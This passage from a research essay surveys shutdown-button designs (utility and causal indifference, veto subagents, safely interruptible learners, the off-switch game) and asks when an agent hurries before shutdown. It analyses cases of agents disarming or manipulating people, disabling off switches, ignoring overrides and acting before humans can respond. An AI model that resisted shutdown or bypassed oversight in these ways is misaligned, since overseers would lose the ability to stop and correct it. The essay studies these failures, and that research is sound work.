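One problem is that Taylor's agent makes bad bets. In the two cases it cares about, the button's state doesn't depend on whether anyone pushes it. Suppose another agent offers it a bet that applies if somebody pushes the button. Taylor's agent wins 3 if the button stays up and loses 2 if it goes down. If *q* is a half and both utilities include the winnings, it accepts. In reality a push almost always works, so the agent loses 2 almost every time. *Stop buttons and causal graphs* has a note calling the design obsolete for this reason.

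The other problem is more dangerous. If people push the button and it doesn't go down, they will try to stop the agent some other way, such as with bombs (Taylor's example). Because the agent cares about exactly this case, it prefers plans that keep the bombs from being used, and Taylor suggests that it might psychologically manipulate people to prevent their use.

In the two-day example, suppose that people push the button with probability *p* and that, if it fails, they stop the agent by force before day two with probability *r*. Suppose also that the shutdown utility ignores day-one work, which previously made the agent build at every *p*. If the button fails, Build is now worth 9 − 8*pr* and Rush is still worth 4. If people are sure to use force (*r* = 1), the agent rushes once *p* is above 0.625.

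The agent won't rush if it can disarm people on day one. Disarming them means giving up its 1 that day, but then nobody can use force and it collects 8 on day two. That is always better than Rush, and better than Build when *pr* is above 0.125. With *p* at 0.7 and *r* at 0.5, Build is worth 6.2 and disarming people is worth 8. The agent has to act on day one because the attack comes before day two. So a design meant to leave the agent indifferent to the button can make it act against people before anyone has touched the button.

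People could promise to leave the agent alone if the button failed, but Taylor thinks this would be brittle and unrealistic. Armstrong finds the same weakness in *Translation counterfactual*. A press by a person is a different event from a press by a random mechanism, so the agent can expect different rewards after each.

Armstrong's alternative doesn't rely on rare events. If the agent's action raises the chance of a press from a half to three quarters, the designers let some of those presses leave the normal goal in place, so that the agent still follows each goal half the time. The agent's beliefs stay accurate, but one press in three no longer changes its goal. In the two-day example the agent can't change *p*, so no adjustment is made, and the agent hurries like an ordinary maximiser if finished work counts after shutdown.

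### Preparing for a press

Carey and Everitt call their version of the design causal indifference. The agent chooses the policy with the highest value of

E[*N* | do(no shutdown request)] + E[*S* | do(shutdown request)].

This is Taylor's formula with *q* = 1/2, apart from a constant factor. In Carey and Everitt's main result, *S* is 0 if the agent shuts down and −*k* if it doesn't, where *k* is a large penalty. They don't apply this to hurrying, but this *S* doesn't depend on day-one work, so Build scores 9, Rush scores 4 and the agent builds at every *p*.

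Under causal indifference, unlike utility indifference, the agent also considers the case where shutdown is requested, so it has a reason to stay able to shut down. If it can stay able to only by building carefully, which lowers its score by 0.1, then ordinary building scores 9 − *k* and careful building scores 8.9. The agent therefore builds carefully if *k* is above 0.1.

*Human Control* proves more generally that the agent will find a policy that obeys if one exists and *k* is large enough. The agent therefore avoids building helpers that won't shut down. It is also ready for a request it had thought impossible, because the formula includes the case where a request is made, whatever its probability.

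The same feature can make the agent too cautious. Suppose careful building isn't available and ordinary building carries a one per cent risk that the agent can't shut down. If *k* is 1,000, Build scores 9 − 10 = −1. Rush scores 4 if it carries no such risk, so the agent rushes even when nobody intends to make a request. The stock is still lost, although the agent isn't rushing in response to *p*.

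Causal indifference doesn't give the agent a reason to keep people properly informed. Carey and Everitt have to assume that an agent with no interest in influencing the shutdown request will leave people able to request shutdown when they should. In a counterexample, the agent gets a small bonus for manipulating a person, who may then fail to ask for shutdown when they want it. The formula treats the request as fixed whether or not the agent manipulates the person, so the agent loses nothing by doing so and takes the bonus. The person gets −1/4 on average, but would have got 0 if the agent had been shut down.

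### Two subagents with vetoes

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) splits the agent into two subagents. The work subagent maximises E[*N* | do(not pressed)] and the shutdown subagent maximises E[*S* | do(pressed)], both using what they have observed. Either can veto any action, in which case the agent takes a default action, such as doing nothing.

The shutdown subagent acts as if the button is certain to go down, and the work subagent acts as if it is certain to stay up. Both will therefore bet all their later influence on the button, so the shutdown subagent takes over if it goes down and the work subagent takes over if it stays up. Before that, any action must be at least as good as the default for both subagents. The shutdown subagent would presumably veto building a helper that pursued only the normal goal. Wentworth and Lorell also argue that the agent won't manipulate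 the button, but they are less confident about that because bets with outside agents might give it a reason to.

Which plan the subagents agree on depends on how they bargain. A reply in the comments suggests the pair should behave roughly like a single maximiser whose probability for the button reflects the subagents' bargaining power more than the evidence. If so, the work subagent's share of the power takes the place of *q*. When the shutdown utility counts day-one work, the agent builds if that share exceeds 0.375. Wentworth and Lorell want to give the work subagent most of the power, which would make the agent patient at every *p*.

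The veto could undo this. One reader imagined an investment that loses 1 at the first step and gains 10 at every later step. The shutdown subagent is sure that there will be no later steps, so it would veto the investment, however unlikely a press actually was. In the two-day example, both plans beat doing nothing on day one, so neither subagent has a reason to veto them. If Build lost 1 on day one instead of gaining 1, a shutdown subagent that counted day-one results would block it. The reply to the reader was that the shutdown utility needn't count such losses. But a shutdown subagent that cares only about stopping may do no better than the default under any plan, and Wentworth and Lorell point out that it could then veto everything.

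For a button that people can press at any time, the proposal uses one subagent for each possible press time and one for no press at all. The subagent for time *T* assumes that the button stays up until *T* and then goes down. If the shutdown utility counts earlier work and the bargain amounts to a weighted average, this produces a discount curve, in which a later gain counts in proportion to the bargaining power of the subagents that expect to be running when it arrives.

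How impatient the agent is then depends heavily on how power is split among the subagents. Another reader argued that any subagent could threaten to veto everything unless it got an equal share. With ten possible press times there would be eleven subagents, so with equal shares a gain that came after all ten times would count for only one eleventh of its value. The agent would be very impatient even if the real chance of a press were one in a thousand.

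Readers also worried about what the subagents might do before the press, and one thought they would try to murder each other to get rid of the veto. Wentworth and Lorell list subagents breaking out of the negotiation as one of the problems they leave open. The bet on the button reduces the temptation, since each subagent already expects full control afterwards, but it doesn't remove it. If the two settle on Build and the shutdown utility counts day-one work, the shutdown subagent expects 1 instead of the 4 it could have had from Rush. It would therefore disable its partner on day one if doing so used up less than 3, and it has no reason to wait because it is certain that it won't have a day two.

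Another objection is that the subagents might agree to build a successor that checks the button only once. If the button is pressed in the first round, the successor shuts down. Otherwise, it pursues the normal goal forever and ignores every later press. The shutdown subagent has no reason to object, because it is sure that the press will come in the first round. A second reader replied that the two-subagent version is meant to handle only one opportunity to press the button. The version with a subagent for each press time appears to block this successor, because a subagent that expects the press in round five would do badly if the successor ignored the button after round one, and could veto it.

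## Does a learner that is safely interruptible hurry?

Compensation and causal-counterfactual designs change what an agent tries to maximise. Safe interruptibility leaves that goal unchanged and concerns how the agent learns. People should be able to interrupt it many times during training without teaching it to avoid interruptions. In the two-day example, such a learner builds at every *p* if its designers treat shutdown as an outside override of its actions, but it hurries if they treat shutdown as the end of a training run.

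### The robot in the rain

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, imagine a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it gets no reward. The average reward for a trip outside is therefore 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

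Like an ordinary maximiser that rushes, the robot settles for a smaller gain because people may cut off the larger one. (By staying indoors it also makes interruptions less likely, which the agent in the two-day example can't do.)

Orseau and Armstrong say this happens because the robot learns about the interventions as if they were part of its task. They propose that an interruption should temporarily replace the agent's policy with one its designers have chosen, such as standing still or stepping back from a cliff. The agent's rewards and observations stay as they were, so it looks as if the agent itself had decided to stop.

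When someone presses the button, the override takes effect with probability θ, a setting inside the agent that is separate from *p*, the chance that anyone presses. θ has to start below 1 because an agent that always stops in some situation never learns what would have happened if it had carried on. It then rises towards 1. Orseau and Armstrong prove that one schedule, θ = 1 − 1/√*n*, is slow enough, where *n* counts the agent's visits to a situation. The agent then has a 50 per cent chance of obeying a press on its fourth visit, 90 per cent on its hundredth and 99 per cent on its ten-thousandth. So it must ignore some presses while it learns, which could be dangerous outside a simulation.

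An agent is safely interruptible if, for any rule about when to interrupt it and any override policy, some schedule in which θ rises to 1 lets it learn the policy that would be best if there were no interruptions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), describes the aim as an agent that acts "just as though it will never experience any further interruptions". Like compensation, this gives early shutdown zero weight.

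*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "interruptibility" more broadly, to mean that operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using mechanisms the agent can't tamper with. An agent could be interruptible in this sense and still hurry.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Both keep a table of values *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimate the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, the algorithm moves the relevant value a little towards a target:

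*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) × *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × target,

where α is a small learning rate. If *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ the new situation and γ the discount factor, the targets are

- **Q-learning:** *r* + γ × the highest *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) among all the actions *a*′ available next;
- **Sarsa:** *r* + γ × *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action that actually comes next.

Orseau and Armstrong don't discuss hurrying, but these rules determine what the agent does in the two-day example. Suppose the agent goes through the example many times, with new stock each time and no discounting. After building, it can finish on day two for 8 or stop for 0, and the override makes it stop.

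If nobody presses the button, both targets for Build are 1 + 8 = 9. If somebody does and the agent stops, Q-learning's target is still 9, because finishing was the best action available even though the agent didn't take it. Sarsa's target is 1 + 0 = 1. Q-learning therefore learns that Build is worth 9 at every *p*, while Sarsa's value settles at

1 + 8(1 − *p*θ).

As θ approaches 1, this falls towards the ordinary maximiser's 1 + 8(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.7, Sarsa favours Build when θ is below about 0.89 and Rush above that, so the agent starts to hurry once it is obedient enough.

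Orseau and Armstrong use a similar choice to prove that Sarsa isn't safely interruptible. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 can get a reward of 0.9 per step where nobody interrupts it, or 1 per step where an override may force it into an action with no reward. Without interruptions, the first option is worth 1.8 in total and the second is worth 2. If the override works at least half the time, the second option is worth less than 1.75, and the agent chooses the first.

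Their repair, Safe-Sarsa, changes only the next action used in the target, which now comes from the agent's own policy instead of from the override. The target for Build is then 9 again, apart from the effect of random exploration, which fades over time.

These proofs assume a finite world in which the agent can get from any situation to any other. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. The agent goes through a fixed list of models and acts on the first that fits everything it has seen, but sometimes explores at random. With a suitable schedule for θ, its average shortfall from the best uninterrupted policy goes to zero, so it would build in nearly every run of the two-day example. Orseau and Armstrong present this agent as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown,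 but it is uncomputable, so nobody could create it.

### Which learners ignore an override?

How a learner responds to interruptions depends on whether its learning target uses the action the agent would have chosen or the one that was carried out. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gave a different explanation for why Sarsa and Q-learning respond differently. Sarsa is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is following, while Q-learning can learn about the best policy while following another. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that this is not the reason, because a version of Sarsa much like Orseau and Armstrong's repair is still on-policy, yet ignores overrides just as Q-learning does.

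Langlois and Everitt also prove that methods that search for the policy with the highest total reward take overrides fully into account. In the two-day example, these methods would hurry like an ordinary maximiser. Policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models, make behaviour more likely if it earned more reward in actual runs, so without some correction they should learn to hurry too. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether designers can easily make policy-search methods safely interruptible.

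Ignoring overrides can also lead an agent to take an early gain at the expense of its future. In one of Langlois and Everitt's tests, an agent crossing a grid can drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves are then random, so it has trouble reaching its goal. In another, it can disable an off switch. Q-learning left the switch alone but drank the whisky, because it ignored the random moves just as it ignored overrides. Ordinary Sarsa avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Designers can get an agent that avoids the whisky and leaves the switch alone by treating the random moves as part of how the world works and the supervisor's interventions as overrides.

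### An override or the end of an episode

Reinforcement learning usually takes place in episodes, and the designers reset the environment after each one. Treating shutdown as the end of an episode is therefore natural. The usual target for the last step of an episode is just the reward *r* for that step, because no more rewards follow.

This gives the agent a reason to hurry again. Q-learning's target for Build is 1 if shutdown comes after day one and 9 otherwise, so the average target is 1 + 8(1 − *p*), the same as for an ordinary maximiser. Q-learning's use of the best next action doesn't help, because shutdown leaves no next action. Safe-Sarsa fails for the same reason.

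Theoretical work also commonly treats shutdown this way. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) models it as a move to a state that gives zero reward forever. The paper proves that, under this model, no single reward function can make a reward-maximising agent meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every environment of a broad class.

Experiments with time limits show that trained agents can hurry as a known end approaches. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop as far as it could in 300 steps. When the robot was given the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward at the last moment, which they call a "photo finish". The fall would have ended its run soon afterwards, but nothing after step 300 counted.

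Pardo and colleagues' remedy for tasks that should continue past the limit is to add the estimated value of the situation in which the agent was cut off:

target = *r* + γ × estimated value of *s*′.

If designers did this at shutdown, the target for Build would be 1 + 8 = 9 again, provided the agent had finished often enough in other runs to learn that finishing is worth 8. A robot trained this way in episodes of 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. In a small grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20, the agent trained without the correction always went to the nearer goal, while the agent trained with it went to the more valuable one.

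Even an override can fail if the designers record it wrongly. Leike and colleagues tested two agents in a corridor where an interruption held them in place half the time unless they first took a longer route to disable it. A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to disable the interruption. Rainbow, a neural-network version of Q-learning, ignored the interruption, but only after the researchers made it update the value of the action carried out (up) instead of the one it proposed (left).

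In the two-day example, recording the proposed action means recording "finish" with a reward of 0 each time the override stops the agent. The Q-learning agent learns to value finishing after a press at 0, so its estimated value for Build falls towards 1 + 8(1 − *p*) and it hurries.

*Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes hiding the interruption from the agent instead. When someone presses the button, people move the real robot while the agent receives a simulation in which it is still working. If day two of the simulation gave a reward of 8, the agent would learn to value Build at 9, but this requires a simulation that matches the task.

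### Learners that work alongside others

An agent can also learn from interruptions to its neighbours. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes control and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a crash. Bob's car gets more reward for going fast, so it learns to follow too closely, which leaves Adam afraid to use his controls even though they still work.

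El Mhamdi and colleagues define a version of safe interruptibility for such groups. Each agent must keep trying every action in every situation, and how it updates its values after a given action must not depend on θ. Q-learners meet this definition if they observe everyone's actions, but not if they see only their own, because the same action then brings different rewards depending on whether someone has interrupted another agent.

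Suppose Build gives a reward of 8 on day two only if a partner helps, and people interrupt the partner with probability *p*. As the partner becomes fully obedient, a Q-learner that can't see its partner's actions will value Build at 1 + 8(1 − *p*). If *p* is high, the learner will rush even though nobody ever interrupts it. El Mhamdi and colleagues' solution is to tell every agent when an interruption has happened and drop those steps from the training data. The only day-two steps left are those with a reward of 8, so the learner values Build at 9.

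Carelessly dropping data from interrupted steps can make faulty stock look sound, which is the same error that conditioning on the button not being pressed can introduce. El Mhamdi and colleagues' proof avoids this error because, in their model, whether a step is interrupted doesn't depend on its outcome. They leave neural networks for later work, since a network may overfit to the situations that interruptions push it into.

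### When the agent can see shutdown coming

Orseau and Armstrong's theorems describe what an agent learns when it is interrupted many times and keeps learning after each interruption. A final shutdown leaves no time for more learning, and it violates the assumption that the agent can always get back to any other situation. A Q-learner trained with overrides would still build before a final shutdown, because the value of Build is still 9 and the value of Rush is still 4 in its table, and it has had no experience that taught it this shutdown is different.

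A warning needn't change this. Suppose a light comes on during day one whenever a press is certain to follow. Q-learning keeps a separate value for building with the light on, but that value is also 9 if the agent has sometimes ignored a press and finished. If the override works every time from the start, the agent never learns what finishing after a press is worth. If its values also start at zero, it learns a value of 1 for building with the light on, and it rushes. Designers who insist on perfect obedience throughout training could therefore cause the agent to hurry.

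Leike and colleagues' test could miss hurrying. It scores an agent only on runs without an interruption, and they note that this can fail if the agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted. Such an agent could hurry in every run that was going to be interrupted and still get a perfect score.

An agent that reasons about the future may start hurrying without ever having been interrupted. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky points out that the method changes only what happens after an actual interruption, so it doesn't help with an AI that foresees one. An AI that learns of its retirement from a message could calculate 1 + 8(1 − *p*) for itself. Yudkowsky adds that a sufficiently advanced AI that knew about the interruptibility code would have no reason to want to keep it.

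Later work has found weaknesses in what agents perceive and remember. Earlier work had assumed perfect perception, but *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) considers an adversary who interferes with the agent. It finds a trade-off between learning the best policy and escaping dangers the adversary creates. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated drones whose policies carry a memory from one step to the next. An override altered that memory, and the drones were more likely to collide after regaining control. Redesigning the memory to account for interruptions cut these collisions by up to 74 per cent. The study concerns performance, not incentives, but it shows that an interruption can affect later behaviour even when the agent has stopped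 learning.

Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions, such as one at 2 a.m. every night or one announced in advance, for future work. They want the agent to accept these and also to arrange its work so that the interruptions do little harm, which they think "may require a completely different solution". Q-learning with overrides isn't such a solution, because its targets assume that the agent will go on to finish. Like a compensated agent, the learner therefore won't give up even 0.1 to build carefully, however much notice it has.

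## Does uncertainty about what people want make an agent wait?

Unlike a safely interruptible learner, which ignores interruptions, the agent in the off-switch game treats them as information. It is trying to serve people but is unsure what they want, so if someone switches it off, they have probably noticed something it missed. This gives the agent a reason to wait for people instead of acting at once, but only if shutdown depends on whether its action is good. If shutdown may come for an unrelated reason, such as a budget cut, the agent can hurry much as an ordinary maximiser does.

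### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine a robot considering an action that is worth *U* to some person, where *U* may be negative. The person knows *U*. The robot has only a probability distribution over it, but its goal is to get the person as much utility as it can. It has three options:

- **Act** at once, bypassing the person, which yields *U*.
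- **Wait**, which means announcing the action and letting the person choose. If they allow it, the result is *U*, and if they switch the robot off, the result is 0.
- **Switch itself off**, which yields 0.

A rational person allows the action unless *U* is negative, so waiting yields *U* when *U* is positive and 0 otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational person is worth at least as much as either other option, and strictly more if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

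For example, an action might be worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 6 − 4 = 2 on average and switching off yields 0. Waiting yields 6 on average, because the person blocks the action whenever it would do harm.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't discuss hurrying, but acting at once would count as hurrying in their game, because the robot would take 2 now instead of waiting for 6. Acting at once also bypasses the off switch, so it combines hurrying with resisting shutdown. Outside the game, an agent could leave the switch alone and finish before anyone had time to press it.

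### Shutdown that has nothing to do with the action

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish being switched off by a person from being struck by lightning. If the off switch were pressed at random, as lightning strikes, and the robot could go ahead with a fixed probability *q*, waiting would be worth *q* times the action's average value. That is never more than the robot would get by choosing the better of acting immediately and switching itself off.

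An agent may face both kinds of shutdown. Suppose the person will decide correctly, but with probability *p* an unrelated shutdown comes first. Waiting is worth 6(1 − *p*) and acting is still worth 2, so the agent acts now once *p* exceeds 2/3. This is close to the threshold of 0.625 in the two-day example. In both cases the agent acts early because it would lose a later gain if it were shut down, without learning anything about its plan.

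The threshold depends on how confident the agent is. If it thinks the action is good with probability *g*, acting is worth 10(2*g* − 1) and waiting is worth 10*g*(1 − *p*), so it hurries when *p* is above 1/*g* − 1.

| Agent's confidence, *g* | Value of acting | Value of waiting if *p* = 0 | Agent hurries when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | never |
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 7.5 | 0.33 |
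| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their argument for waiting holds even if the robot is highly confident about what people want. That is true when *p*, the risk of unrelated shutdown, is zero, but a confident robot gains so little by waiting that even a small risk is enough to make it act without waiting.

Many shutdowns fall between a considered judgement and an accident. Let the chance that shutdown comes before the person answers be *a* if the action is good and *b* if it is bad. If the action is bad, an early shutdown makes no difference, because the person would have refused the action anyway. Waiting is therefore worth 6(1 − *a*), whatever *b* is, and the agent has reason to hurry only to the extent that it expects false alarms, in which it is shut down even though the action is good.

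So two agents facing the same overall risk of shutdown can behave differently. If the chance of shutdown is 0.7 whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 1.8, so the agent acts. If a bad action is certain to bring shutdown and a good one brings it half the time, the overall chance is still 0.7, but waiting is worth 3, so the agent waits.

The risk of a false alarm is one disadvantage of waiting, and the original game assumes that waiting has none. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines this assumption and two others, that the person is rational and that the game is played once. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the game, in which a robot pursues a person's goal while learning what that goal is. Freedman and Gleave find that minor changes to these assumptions can produce agents that no longer defer. In the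 example, the agent will still wait if it loses less than 4 by waiting.

### People who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because a toddler can't judge when to use one. For less extreme cases, they model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake and who allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)). A larger β means a more erratic person.

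If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

σ² × *S* − |μ| × *C*.

*S* is how steeply, on average, the person's chance of approving rises with *U*, and *C* is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the press carries information, and the second is what it would expect to lose if the press were random.

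Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, calculate where the two terms balance. The agent waits if |μ| is at most σ²/2β. If σ and β are both 1, it waits before taking an action it expects to be worth up to 0.5, and doubling σ raises this limit to 2. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* covers any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

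The person's mistakes also make an agent hurry at a lower *p*. If the person in the example gives the wrong answer with probability ε, waiting is worth 6 − 10ε when there is no unrelated shutdown. At ε = 0.2 this is 4, and the agent hurries once *p* is above 0.5 instead of 2/3. When ε is above 0.4, the person is more likely to be wrong than the agent is, so the agent acts without waiting even if *p* is zero.

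A much smaller risk is enough to make a confident agent act without waiting. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for its user, Alice. It thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. The assistant therefore books without asking if Alice's answer has more than about a 1.2 per cent chance of being misleading, which might happen because the line is noisy or because Alice is lying or deceiving herself. A similar probability *p* of an unrelated shutdown before it can book has the same effect, since 40.5(1 − *p*) falls below 40 when *p* passes about 1.2 per cent.

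Neth also distinguishes learning from deferring. An agent that defers has to do what the person says, whereas one that only wants information can listen to the person and then ignore the answer. If Alice's answers were misleading two per cent of the time, the assistant would book the hotel whatever she said.

Some agents might not want the information. Neth's examples include agents that give extra weight to the worst case and agents that doubt they will update their beliefs correctly. Such doubts could be reasonable, because exact updating is often too hard to compute.

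### A wrong starting point

An agent's designers may give it the wrong initial beliefs about what people want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an agent with a ten per cent chance of having a sign error in its reward function. One action is really worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The faulty agent values the action at 2 + 52θ, which is positive either way, so it ignores an order to shut down. In five per cent of cases the agent is faulty and θ is 1, and the action loses 50. This reduces the average payoff by 2.5, more than the best possible gain of 2, so the average cannot be positive whatever the person does.

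Carey then makes the agent obey a shutdown order automatically, rather than decide whether to obey. The person can now get 0.9 on average by asking for a safe action worth 1 and shutting down any agent that does something else. But if a faulty agent can avoid the one place where the button works, it does, and the loss returns. Carey doesn't consider hurrying, but the same agent would have a similar reason to take the bad action before the order could arrive.

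Overconfidence has the same effect in the +10 or −10 example. If a design error makes the agent 99 per cent sure that an action is good when the true probability is 60 per cent, it hurries whenever *p* is above about one per cent. At *p* = 0.05, hurrying yields 2 on average, while waiting would yield 5.7.

Neth argues that this defeats much of the purpose of the off-switch game. The game was appealing because designers wouldn't have to write down exactly what people want, but specifying the right starting beliefs may be just as hard. The problem is worst for actions that nobody can undo. One of Neth's examples is using up a non-renewable resource. Another, which comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is a climate plan that permanently turns the sky orange.

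Designers could deliberately make an agent less certain about what people want, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes it less useful. In their simulations, the agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss from extra uncertainty grew with the number of actions it had to choose from. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the more basic problem that the off-switch result assumes the agent is already trying to maximise a person's utility, which nobody yet knows how to ensure.

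### Private information and other agents

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the person knows everything the agent does. In one of their examples, a person wants to delete some files and an assistant has obtained code to do it. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

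| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person does best to allow the code only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. The average can rise to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern, because the person then knows that the code is modern whenever the assistant waits.

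So even a perfectly rational person can be better off if the agent sometimes acts first. This isn't hurry in the strict sense, because the assistant runs legacy code immediately even when there is no risk of an unrelated shutdown. It still waits with modern code at any *p* below 1, because running that code without waiting is worth 0 on average.

Giving people more information doesn't always make the assistant wait more. In a variant with three versions of the system, the assistant always waits if the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If the person sees the whole number, the assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Garber and colleagues do find one dependable remedy, which is to let the assistant report everything it has observed. Always waiting is then among the best plans.

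*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adapts this game and proves that a small set of separate utilities is enough to make an agent corrigible in it. But the agent there can act without permission only by disabling the switch, so the proof doesn't show whether an agent that leaves the switch working would hurry.

Competition with another agent can also give an agent a reason not to wait. Agrawal and colleagues describe two agents that each control an advertising campaign, with a manager who can stop either one. Each is mildly optimistic about its own campaign and equally pessimistic about the other's. On its own, each would wait, since it values waiting at 0.49 and launching at 0.48. Together, they both launch without asking, because an agent that waits risks the manager running only the other campaign. By their own estimates, they then get −0.10 and 0.10, instead of the 0.39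 and 0.40 they would have got if both had waited. These agents are rushing to get ahead of each other, and neither expects an unrelated shutdown.

### An agent with nothing left to learn

An agent's uncertainty may not last, because its confidence that an action is good moves towards 0 or 1 as it observes people. By the formula above, an agent that is almost certain the action is good will act rather than wait if there is even a very small risk of an unrelated shutdown.

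This does little harm if the agent has learned what people really want, because they would have approved the action anyway. But if it started from bad assumptions, it may become certain of something false, and people's attempts to stop it will no longer change its mind. So uncertainty can make up for a designer's mistakes only while the agent is still learning, unless its learning method eventually leads it to the right answer.

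Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. In their game the person's decision is the only source of information, and an agent with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. The risk of shutdown can have a similar effect. Suppose the agent in the example can run a quick test that shows whether the action is good but reduces its payoff by 1. Testing and then acting on the result is worth 5 whatever *p* is, so once *p* is above 1/6 the agent prefers to test and make a well-informed choice without asking anyone.

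### A request to stop as evidence

Thorstad uses the reasoning behind the off-switch game to argue that shutdown may be less of a problem than many researchers think. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but prefers to drop it once told to. Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorem about resisting shutdown likewise describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down.

A request to stop is a credible sign that carrying on could be disastrous, especially if people can express how worried they are, so the agent should take rare catastrophes more seriously. The request also becomes part of the history that the agent has preferences about, so an agent that cares about respecting people's wishes will see a difference between preventing shutdown when nobody has objected and preventing it after being told to stop.

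Thorstad is writing about resistance, but the point about evidence applies to hurrying too. Suppose the agent in the example receives a shutdown request with just enough time left to act. If people are more than one and a half times as likely to make the request when the action is bad as when it is good, the chance that it is good falls from 0.6 to below a half, and acting is no longer worthwhile. For an agent that was 99 per cent sure the action was good, that ratio would have to be more than 99. But if the request also convinces this agent that there is a one per cent chance of an outcome worth −1,000, acting is worth about −0.3, so even this agent holds back.

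Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, also make the value of shutdown depend on what the person has said. They give a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so no amount of successful work can justify evading it. This makes the agent obey the instruction but doesn't determine what the agent does before receiving it. Rush and Build both allow an orderly shutdown, so they tie on the higher priority, and the agent chooses between them as an ordinary maximiser would.

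### Scheduled shutdowns and budget cuts

Thorstad's argument is about agents whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, and it doesn't carry over easily to an agent that people retire on a fixed date or because the money has run out. Such a shutdown is equally likely whether the agent's current action is good or bad, so the agent remains 60 per cent confident that the action is good. In its last minutes it still expects a value of 2 from acting and 0 from stopping, so it acts. An agent that mistakes a safety shutdown for a budget cut will do the same.

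The agent might still hold back out of respect for people's wishes, but only if it knows what they want. An order to shut down at five o'clock doesn't cover how the agent should spend the afternoon. Operators who want it to leave unfinished decisions alone would have to add that to the order.

The agent may also have a reason to wait that the game leaves out. In the game, shutdown is worth 0 because the action then never happens, but after a budget cut, people may still be able to check the action and carry it out themselves. If this is worth *v* to them on average, waiting is worth 6(1 − *p*) + *pv*, which is at least 2 whenever *v* is at least 2. For instance, if people can recover half of the 6, the agent waits at every *p*. The agent counts this later gain because its goal is the person's utility.

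If nobody can take over the work and the agent's beliefs are accurate, acting once *p* is above 2/3 is also the best choice for people. Operators can remove the agent's reason to hurry by always answering its questions before a scheduled shutdown, since *p* is the chance that shutdown comes before the person's answer.

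## Do incomplete preferences settle whether an agent hurries?

The off-switch game gives an agent a reason to wait for people. Another approach is to build an agent that has preferences between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between outcomes in which it runs for different lengths. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent won't give anything up to delay its shutdown. But the proof doesn't settle whether the agent hurries. In the two-day example, it allows the agent to choose either Rush or Build, and one natural rule for deciding between them makes the agent hurry exactly as an ordinary maximiser does.

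### Preferential gaps

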